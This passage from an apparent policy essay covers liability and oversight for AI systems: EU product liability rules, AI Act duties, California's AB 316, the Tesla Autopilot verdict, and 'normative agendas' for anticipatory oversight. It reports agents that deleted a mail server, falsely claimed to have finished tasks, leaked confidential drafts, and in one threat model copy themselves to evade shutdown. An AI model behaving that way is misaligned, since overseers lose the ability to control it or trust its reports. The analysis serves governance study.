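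However, the family might fail to prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A system that does better than human radiologists will still miss some cancers, so one miss does not show that it is defective.

The hospital is not on the directive's list of liable businesses either, unless it built or substantially modified the system. To claim against the hospital or the radiologist, the family would need other national law, under which victims usually must prove fault. The directive therefore shares liability along the supply chain but mostly leaves out those who use the product.

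Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a victim who cannot identify a liable business established in the EU can ask the distributor that sold the product to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to do so within a month becomes liable itself, even if it does not know who made the product. The same rule covers some online platforms.

This would not have helped Scott Shambaugh identify the person behind the agent that attacked him. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. It also doesn't cover damage to reputation, only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that the victim does not use purely for work. Hugging Face could not have used the directive either, because it covers only damage suffered by natural persons.

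The directive also deals with part of Matthias's worry about machines that learn. A court must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. A manufacturer that still controls the software cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. It can do so, however, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Governments may remove this defence for some kinds of product. Where they keep it, some victims of the unforeseeable faults Matthias had in mind will go uncompensated.

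The directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, but it needs national laws to give it effect. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported on 3 November that only Hungary and Croatia had finished theirs. That count missed Germany, which had published its act a week earlier, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, though its government said it would meet the deadline. In Britain, the Law Commission has proposed similar treatment for software and AI. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) says the commission's consultation is open until 14 January 2027.

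The directive does less to shape incentives. It lets a business that has paid the victim recover money from the others, but leaves the terms to national law. A country could base recovery on fault or on equal shares, and equal shares would bring back the dilemma of the three firms.

### Finding out who was careless

Contribution according to fault works only if a court can find out who was at fault, which is often hard with AI. A court might manage this in some cases and split the loss equally in the rest. Each firm in the example then still does better by taking care, as long as the court identifies who was at fault in more than one case in nine. If the precaution costs 0.8 million, which is still less than it saves, the court has to do so in more than five cases in nine. Weak evidence therefore most discourages expensive precautions, such as delaying a release for further tests.

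Under the European Union directive, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence once a victim has shown that her claim is plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their versions, which makes the test easier to meet. These rules help a victim more than they help a firm seeking contribution from another firm, because a defect does not prove carelessness.

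The Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) describes a German parliamentary hearing in April at which speakers disagreed about how much a company should have to reveal. A representative of the chambers of commerce said that the draft law lacked safeguards for trade secrets and could raise product prices. The consumer federation wanted victims to be able to demand evidence before going to court. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor at the Humboldt University in Berlin, saw little need for that, because a company that expects a court order has a reason to show its evidence early, if only to discourage a hopeless claim.

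Wagner also doubted whether Germany had the power to order disclosure from third parties, but parliament provided for it anyway. German courts will be able to demand evidence from suppliers, software providers and regulators who are not being sued. This matters for shared responsibility because the records that show what went wrong often belong to a company outside the case. But A&O Shearman point out that a third party may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and that the court does not presume a defect when a third party withholds evidence.

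Victims lost another source of help when the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, formally in the second half of 2025 according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). The Commission had proposed the directive in 2022 for victims who have to prove fault, as the patient's family would against the hospital. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about a high-risk system. If the victim proved the defendant's fault and showed that it was reasonably likely to have led to the AI's output, or to its failure to produce one, the court could also have presumed that it did. The victim would still have had to prove that the output or the failure caused the harm.

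That presumption addressed the difficulty of proving causation. A family might be able to show that a hospital never trained its staff to use the system, but not that training would have changed the outcome. Without the proposal, the family has to rely on whatever help national law gives.

### Separate duties under the AI Act

The law can also give each party its own duties that apply before any harm occurs. If a hospital must train its staff and a developer must test its system, neither can meet its duty by pointing to the other's work. A regulator can act against either one without working out what share of a future harm that party would bear.

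The EU's AI Act gives duties to both the "provider" and the "deployer" of a high-risk system. The provider is the organisation that makes the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer is the one that uses it. Article 14, on human oversight, applies mainly to providers. *Article 26*, reproduced on the European Commission's online AI Act Service Desk, lists deployers' duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report a serious incident to the provider immediately, and then to the authorities.

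These duties are much more specific than a general duty to be responsible. Uber would have had trouble showing that a lone operator on a familiar route had the "necessary support". The duties start on the same dates as those in Article 14, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the Product Liability Directive gives a victim three years to sue, starting when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who is liable. A hospital that keeps its logs for only the minimum period may have deleted them before a patient's family finds a lawyer. Other laws or the nature of the system may require the hospital to keep them longer.

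A company's role can also change. Suppose an employer sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the employer becomes the provider of that system and takes on the provider's duties, and the original developer stops being its provider. The same happens when a company substantially modifies a high-risk system. It also happens when a company sells one under its own name, although a contract can then allocate the duties differently.

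This transfers responsibility instead of sharing it. A regulator knows whom to approach, but the employer probably knows less about the chatbot than anyone else involved. The Act therefore requires the original developer to cooperate. An amendment of July 2026 specified that this includes providing technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system can fail, and access for testing.

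A developer can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a developer that means the restriction and tries to enforce it, but less fair if the developer knows that many customers ignore it and willingly sells to them anyway. The employer would then have all the provider's duties but no right under this article to the information it needs to fulfil them.

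### Blaming the machine

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and argued, in effect, before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline liable for what was on its website.

California has since put the same idea into a statute. Since 1 January 2026, Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition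 more cautiously as "narrow but targeted".

The cautious description is better because defendants can still dispute that they caused the harm or could have foreseen it. The statute bars a developer from arguing that its system acted by itself, but the developer may argue that nobody could have predicted what the system would do. This is close to Matthias's argument, and it may succeed in some of the same cases. Defendants may also present evidence that another person or company was at fault.

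Under a measure that California voters approved in 1986, defendants at fault are jointly liable for a victim's economic losses, such as medical bills, but each pays compensation for suffering only in proportion to its fault. If 5 million of the 9 million loss is economic, the three firms are equally at fault, and one is insolvent, the victim receives the whole 5 million but only two thirds of the other 4 million, or about 7.7 million in all.

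A jury in Florida divided fault in this way between the maker of an automated system and its user. In 2019 a driver in Key Largo was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to pay attention. He dropped his phone, reached for it, and ran into a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million to punish the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

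The facts resemble those in Tempe, where prosecutors charged only the operator. A civil jury could find that a driver looking for his phone was mostly to blame and still hold the manufacturer liable for a system that let him do so. But Florida has largely abolished joint liability for negligence, so Tesla did not have to cover the driver's share of about $86 million, which hardly any driver could pay. The punitive award was larger than that share, but victims cannot count on punitive damages because they depend on how badly the company behaved.

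### Contracts that move the risk

Firms often decide by contract who will ultimately pay. A large developer may require a small customer to reimburse it for any claim, which is called an indemnity. If one of the three firms has an indemnity from another, its precaution still costs 0.4 million but saves it nothing, so it has less reason to take care than under an equal split. The customer pays for faults it could not have found or repaired.

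The European Union directive prevents a contract from limiting what a business owes the injured person, so the family can still sue the developer whatever the hospital has signed. But the developer can pay the family and then demand the money from its customer under an indemnity, which weakens its reason to take care. Joint liability preserves some of that reason, because the developer bears the loss if the customer cannot reimburse it.

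The directive also contains an exception for small software companies. A manufacturer that builds such a company's software into its product can agree by contract not to recover anything from the company if the software is defective. A start-up can then sell to a large manufacturer without risking bankruptcy over one fault, and the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. But the start-up no longer has a direct financial reason to test its software, so the manufacturer will have to provide one, for instance by making payment depend on the tests.

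Contracts can also make responsibility clearer. Matheson advises medical companies to establish who can change each safety-critical digital part, who reviews its performance and who decides when to fix it. It also advises them to write contracts that support those arrangements and give access to the information needed to investigate. OpenAI and Anthropic could have used such terms with Irregular to settle who had to check the test machines. The advice works best between firms with similar bargaining power, because a hospital that needs a particular model may have to accept the developer's terms.

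### Managers, criminals and auditors

Companies pay the fines and compensation, and the managers who made the decisions may have left by then. Britain tried to address this in banking after the 2008 financial crisis. Since 2016, banks have had to make named senior managers responsible for particular parts of the business. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those parts, regulators can punish the manager if she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament had first planned to make managers prove they had taken those steps, but in 2016 it put the burden of proof on regulators, which made the duty fairer to managers but harder to enforce.

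A similar rule for AI would have been useful at Uber, where nobody in the self-driving division worked solely on safety. Naming a manager for each test programme would not reduce anyone else's responsibility, but everyone would know who had to ask about a missing second operator. The AI Act comes closest to this in requiring providers to set out the responsibilities of their managers and staff, but it lets the companies decide who does what. Article 26 requires deployers to appoint individual overseers, who usually have much less power than the executives and risk becoming the moral crumple zone.

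Criminal law can also hold individuals responsible, but it usually requires intent or another guilty state of mind. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines a user who tells a team of AI agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people through an online job platform to carry out parts of it. A hired courier who does not know what is in the parcel is normally innocent, and the agents cannot have intent in law. If the user is anonymous, or gave lawful instructions that the agents exceeded, there may be nobody to convict.

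Krook proposes offences that do not require intent. Users and hired workers would be liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for public harm and systemic risks. The proposal is more convincing for developers, who can test and restrict their agents, than for the courier, who may need the money and cannot see the rest of the plan. Convicting the courier would satisfy the demand that someone be held responsible, but it would punish the person with the least control.

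Outside audits could make several of these rules work better. An auditor who records what each firm tested, and when, creates evidence before anyone has a reason to dispute it. In the example of the three firms, this would make the court more likely to find out who was careless, which would make the more expensive precautions worthwhile for the firms. Unlike the White House accord, a statute could let a court order an audit and require the auditor to send its findings to a regulator as well as to the company that pays it.

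Engineers who expect an audit may rely on it and check less carefully themselves. To discourage this, the law can make clear that a clean audit does not excuse a company from its own duties. It can also make the auditor liable for careless work, but an auditor that could owe all of a very large loss may refuse the job or charge more than a small developer can afford.

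## Whether control and shared responsibility can be combined

A law can require a company to fit an AI system with a stop button and also hold several firms responsible for the harm if nobody presses it. Control and shared responsibility may therefore be less opposed than their defenders suppose.

### Two different questions

Control is the ability to act on a system, while responsibility is what people owe one another, so a person can have one without the other. A visitor standing beside a factory's emergency stop can halt the robot but does not have to explain its faults. If a robot lawnmower injures a neighbour's child while its owner is abroad, the owner can do nothing at that moment but still owes the family an explanation.

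The answers about control and responsibility still constrain each other. An engineer who must answer for a system she had no authority to halt is in a moral crumple zone. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the problem remains if the organisation leaves her responsible while someone else has control. It can either give her the power to halt the system or move the responsibility to whoever has that power. As *Meaningful human control* (2021) points out, the power has to be real and not merely formal.

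The two views still conflict after the questions are separated, because each also includes a claim about what makes oversight succeed. A hospital that accepts the distinction must still decide whether to spend money on a person who can stop the system or on clearer duties for everyone involved. Combining the views requires showing how control and duty fit together in one practice.

### An agenda set in advance

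The most developed attempt to combine control and shared responsibility is *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, by Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026). (Maximilian Kiener is the philosopher who argued for strict moral answerability.) In their main example, the leader of a research group lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges or declines meetings and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour, too many for her to approve one by one.

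Over a week the agent declines many meetings, each for a sensible reason, such as a scheduling conflict. Most of the refusals go to students, because they tend to ask at short notice, and the researcher considers supervising students a central part of her job. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to a colleague who asked for it. After half a dozen such messages, confidential work is circulating widely, although no single message looked wrong.

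Baum and colleagues describe the problem using a distinction from earlier work on meaningful human control, between "proximal" reasons, which bear on the next action, and "distal" reasons, which are the plans, values and commitments behind it. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly. A human secretary picks up distal reasons from colleagues, and the researcher can ask whether he has understood them. She cannot rely on either method with an AI agent, so she has to set out her distal reasons before it starts work.

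Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a "normative agenda". It has four kinds of content, shown here with invented entries for the secretary agent.

| Content | What it settles | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | What the agent should pursue, and what comes first in a conflict | Keep the calendar workable, but protect time for students first |
| Authorisation boundaries | What the agent may do, and with which data and people | Decline meetings, but never send out unpublished manuscripts |
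| Considerations | Values and norms to weigh when the rules do not settle a case | Supervision matters more than publicity |
| Escalation triggers | When the agent must hand a matter to a person | The agent is about to refuse the same student twice |

The triggers restore ordinary control, with the researcher stepping in to decide, but only in situations she has chosen beforehand. Anticipatory oversight therefore adds to real-time intervention rather than replacing it.

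The agenda cannot list every exception to its entries. For example, the researcher may let the agent decline unsolicited requests from the media, but she would not want it to turn away an old collaborator who is writing as a journalist. Baum and colleagues therefore treat the entries as reasons that other reasons can outweigh, and expect her to keep revising them.

Writing the agenda also has no effect unless the agent responds to it. Developers can train the agent to follow such reasons, build limits into its software, or surround it with barriers such as a sandbox and automatic monitors. Baum and colleagues expect a real system to need all three.

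### Specification, runtime and inspection

The researcher writes the agenda in the "specification" phase, perhaps trying out a draft on simulated messages. The agent then acts during "runtime". In the "inspection" phase she compares what it did with the agenda, revises the agenda, and starts again. She might inspect the day's work every evening, look for longer patterns each month, and rewrite the whole agenda when she changes jobs.

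Inspection can reveal expectations that she had never put into words. She may realise how strongly she feels about student meetings only when she sees a week of refusals. She may also find cases where the agenda left the agent to choose between two considerations. Inspection also gives people affected by the agent's choices an occasion to object.

Of Sheridan's five functions, this has the supervisor do less monitoring and more planning, teaching and learning, which fits the evidence that people monitor machines badly. The drawback is that she learns partly from harm the agent has already done. A student can usually get another appointment, but nobody can recall a leaked manuscript, so the researcher needs a firm boundary or a trigger from the first day for harms that can't be undone.

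The cycle also requires software that lets the researcher express her reasons without reducing them to a flat list of rules. She must be able to read its records, so they can't consist of a million machine-written justifications. Her revisions must take effect before the next inspection.

### Overseeing as doing one's duty

Companies often design their controls first and ask later who is responsible if they fail, which can leave the second question without an answer. Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight avoids this, because whoever carries it out is already meeting a responsibility. Their argument has three premises:

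1. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty, attached to a person's role, to guard against harm that her activities may cause others.
2. The agenda sets out the reasons that her roles make binding on her, so anticipatory oversight is also based on roles.
3. When the activity is using an AI agent, guarding against harm consists in setting, applying and revising the agenda.

They conclude that a principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts, fulfills her duty by overseeing the agent in this way. Overseeing the agent and fulfilling that duty are the same activity.

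Basing the agenda on roles also gives them an answer to Veluwenkamp, who worried that if everyone has the same moral reasons, tracking those reasons cannot show who is responsible. Even if everyone ultimately has a reason to respect confidentiality, it enters this agenda because the researcher belongs to an institution with a confidentiality rule, so the agent is tracking her reasons in particular. The answer works less well for someone like the anonymous operator of the OpenClaw agent, who had no recognised role to base an agenda on.

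The third premise is the most doubtful. A driver guards against accidents by steering carefully, but also by servicing the brakes and staying home in a snowstorm. The researcher could likewise decide not to use the agent, or warn her students that software is answering her mail. Baum and colleagues reply that the decision to deploy is part of the practice, since a principal who cannot oversee an agent properly has a duty to wait. They add that perfunctory oversight does not count. These replies save the premise but make it less informative. If every sensible precaution is part of the agenda, "maintain the agenda" means little more than "take care". The agenda still adds a written commitment that other people can compare with what the agent did.

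The argument covers only the researcher's duties in her own role. The provider that makes the agent and any organisation that appoints an overseer have separate duties, much as they do under the AI Act. The combination is therefore a form of shared responsibility in which each party is responsible for the part of the system it can influence.

### Who answers when the secretary agent does harm

Suppose the agenda was sound and the researcher inspected regularly, but a collaborator's confidential draft still leaked through a kind of exchange that nobody had seen before. She owes the collaborator an account but does not deserve blame. This is strict moral answerability applied to a software agent. Shoemaker has objected that people can answer only for harms they had a chance to respond to. Kiener replies that the researcher had an earlier chance, when she chose her precautions against leaks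 in general. The collaborator keeps his claim to an account even if she cannot reconstruct why the software sent the draft.

Suppose she left students out of the agenda, or stopped inspecting for a term. A student who lost his supervision can ask her why. She might justify the refusals by showing that the agent ranked his requests correctly against urgent deadlines. Or she might admit that the agenda should have separated students from strangers, but offer an excuse, such as that she could not reasonably have known how the agent would treat them. If she can do neither, she is open to blame. A term without inspections would be hard to excuse, because she only had to read the records.

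In a third case, the researcher had forbidden the agent to send out manuscripts and had checked its work, but the software lost the instruction or the agent acted against it. Here the provider is responsible, because it built the mechanism that was supposed to make the agent follow her instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which researchers deliberately probed live agents for faults, describes similar failures. One agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because somebody else had asked it to. Others reported that they had finished a task when they had not, which would mislead an overseer who relied on their reports.

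One leak can make both the researcher and the provider answerable. Baum and colleagues hold each of them fully answerable, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. The collaborator would ask the researcher why she trusted an agent with his draft and the provider why a plain prohibition failed, and a complete answer to one question would not answer the other.

Baum and colleagues consider the order in which victims should question the parties a manageable governance problem. That seems right for two named parties who have a contract with each other. Baum and colleagues leave the question of who should compensate the collaborator to be settled separately.

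### Objections to the agenda

An agenda, a record of inspections and a list of revisions look like control even if nobody is exercising any. Baum and colleagues admit that their proposal could become a show put on for regulators. They reply that the proposal makes pretence easier to recognise, because a real agenda contains reasons and a real inspection examines patterns over time. Neither sign is very reliable, since a chatbot can write a page of plausible reasons in seconds. Their better reply is that the principal is still answerable, however tidy her paperwork is.

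Another objection concerns moral luck, the way people's moral standing can depend on things they did not control. Two equally careful researchers might have identical agendas, but only one receives a message that the agenda does not cover, and a draft leaks. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal only shifts the luck, from whether the agent happens to act well to whether the agenda happens to anticipate the cases that arise. They reply that the unlucky researcher must answer for the leak but can still have a good excuse, and that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it. But a gap in an agenda tends to look obvious after a leak, so this protects her only if the people judging her can ignore hindsight.

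A more practical difficulty is that oversight takes time. If the agent handles 30 items an hour for 40 hours a week, the researcher has 1,200 items to inspect, which takes five hours at 15 seconds each. She could read a random tenth in half an hour, but if six of the items were forwarded manuscripts, the sample would miss all six about 53 percent of the time. If she thought to search for attachments, she would find them all at once.

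Baum and colleagues answer that better tools should lighten the work and that organisations must treat the time it still takes as non-negotiable. They present this as a condition for their proposal to work and do not claim that employers will meet it. They also acknowledge that an employer's policies may limit what the researcher can put in the agenda, and that the people affected need recognised standing and resources to object. A student who needs a reference from the researcher may prefer not to complain.

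### Several agents and several principals

Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person who supervises one or more agents. They leave out the cases where sharing responsibility is hardest: agents that negotiate with one another, oversight shared by several principals, and principals that are institutions. The last exclusion is large, since hospitals, banks and government agencies all use AI as institutions.

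Even the secretary agent might not stay within these limits. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that a system built to deal with people changes when the person at the other end starts using an agent. For example, a student's agent, acting for a different principal, might respond to each refusal from the researcher's agent by asking for three more meeting slots. Both agendas could be sensible, but the researcher can neither read nor revise the student's.

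*MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for situations in which no principal has authority over the others' agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations accept common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation can see and stop less of what happens in each successive setting.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce has left open how a contract that allocates risk in advance would affect claims in negligence, or claims that one party is liable for another's wrongs, when several AI agents are involved. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down who did what in overseeing a hiring system, they noticed a risk that responsibility would diffuse even between the two people formally assigned to oversee it.

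Tibebu and Shemtaga find a more hopeful precedent in Elinor Ostrom, who showed that overlapping local authorities can manage a shared resource where a central one fails. But people can enforce rules more easily on neighbours they recognise, and Reid and colleagues note that on the open internet someone can easily create new identities for an agent and so escape a bad reputation.

### Whether one party must be able to stop everything

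Combining control and shared responsibility still leaves some conflicts between the two views. Suppose three hospitals use AI agents to buy medicines on the same online market. A rumour of a shortage spreads, and each agent orders more of an antibiotic because the others are doing so. Each hospital has accepted a duty to prevent panic buying and can switch off its own agent. But all three wait, because the first hospital to switch off its agent may run out of the drug.

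FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece, argues that someone must have the power to suspend a deployment. The control view is right about this case, because three duties to press three separate buttons do not give anyone the ability to stop the market. The company that runs the market is the obvious candidate to hold that power. However, if it halts trading for too long, a hospital ward may go without antibiotics, and someone will have to be accountable for that as well.

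The hospitals and the company would therefore have to agree beforehand when the company may halt trading and who bears the loss. Reid and colleagues take their model from the "circuit breakers" of financial markets, which suspend trading in an emergency. They also warn that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads across several platforms, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for trying. On the open internet, there may be nobody to give that power to.

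Supporters of shared responsibility can still argue that one party need not hold all the power to limit or stop an AI system. In a medical example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist can override a single result, a committee can restrict the system to certain patients, and the clinical lead can suspend its use. The market needs at least one party that can stop all of it, but the hospitals should keep their own power to stop the systems they use.

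### Whether to forbid systems that nobody can control

Suppose a company offers an AI system to balance a region's electricity supply. It acts within milliseconds, and nobody can follow its decisions or safely interrupt it. The developer, the grid operator and the regulator each sign a declaration of full responsibility, and the developer sets aside money for victims. A strict believer in control would still forbid the system, but a believer in shared responsibility would find it harder to object, since every party has accepted its duty.

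The signatures give the residents someone to sue and the signatories a reason to be careful, but they are not enough, because the residents bear the risk of a blackout and have not signed anything. Yet a ban would also be hard to defend if long trials showed that the system halved the number of blackouts and ordinary fuses limited the damage it could do.

Baum and colleagues are closer to the control side, although their theory is also about responsibility. They say that if a high-risk agent requires anticipatory oversight but cannot support it, the principal should defer deployment until it can. They believe that present agents probably fall short. Their conclusion about deferral is a moral one, and they leave open whether deploying such an agent would also break the AI Act, which requires oversight in proportion to a system's risk, autonomy and context.

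But their standard does not require a person to be able to interrupt every action, so the grid system might meet it if its operators could set the terms on which it acts, understand its records and correct it between runs. This is a better test than a working stop button or a set of signatures, provided that something limits the harm between inspections.

Accepting responsibility sometimes cannot make up for a lack of control. Reid and colleagues describe "rogue replication", in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and evades shutdown, so that its copies keep running without anyone's permission. They suggest precautions such as capping spending and the number of copies, and using models that are not capable enough to do this. If a developer could not rule out rogue replication, no declaration of responsibility would justify releasing the agent, because its signatories could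 not repair the harm or stop it from growing.

### Where to spend limited effort

Imagine a hospital whose AI system reads 10,000 scans a year and misses 50 cancers. The hospital can afford one new post. It could hire a doctor to reread a random fifth of the scans, with the power to overrule the AI. Those scans would include about ten of the missed cancers, and if she noticed half of them, she would catch five.

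The hospital could instead hire an analyst to compare the AI's results with patients' later outcomes and hold the developer to its duty to repair faults. Suppose 30 of the 50 misses come from one model of scanner. If the analyst discovers this after six months and the developer fixes it, the hospital avoids 15 misses in the first year and 30 in each later year. If there is no such pattern, the analyst may prevent none. With these invented figures, the analyst is the better choice in the first year if the chance of finding a pattern is above one in three, and in later years if it is above one in six.

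Money spent on the doctor is an investment in control, while money spent on the analyst mainly helps to make several parties do their duty. Under either view, the hospital needs evidence about the errors before it can choose. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes dividing liability according to how well each party can prevent harm beforehand and what resources it has to remedy harm afterwards. The ability to prevent harm is also a sensible guide to spending, and it favours the analyst if the errors have a common cause that the developer can remove.

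Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, would spend more on education, from school to professional training, so that people in many roles can recognise when a system needs attention. They argue that this lasts longer and costs less than constantly revised rules and audits, but they have not yet tested the idea. A hospital that can afford only one more salary cannot wait for this education to take effect. It could hire the analyst, but it would also have to give somebody the authority to stop using the AI on the affected scans while the developer repairs it.
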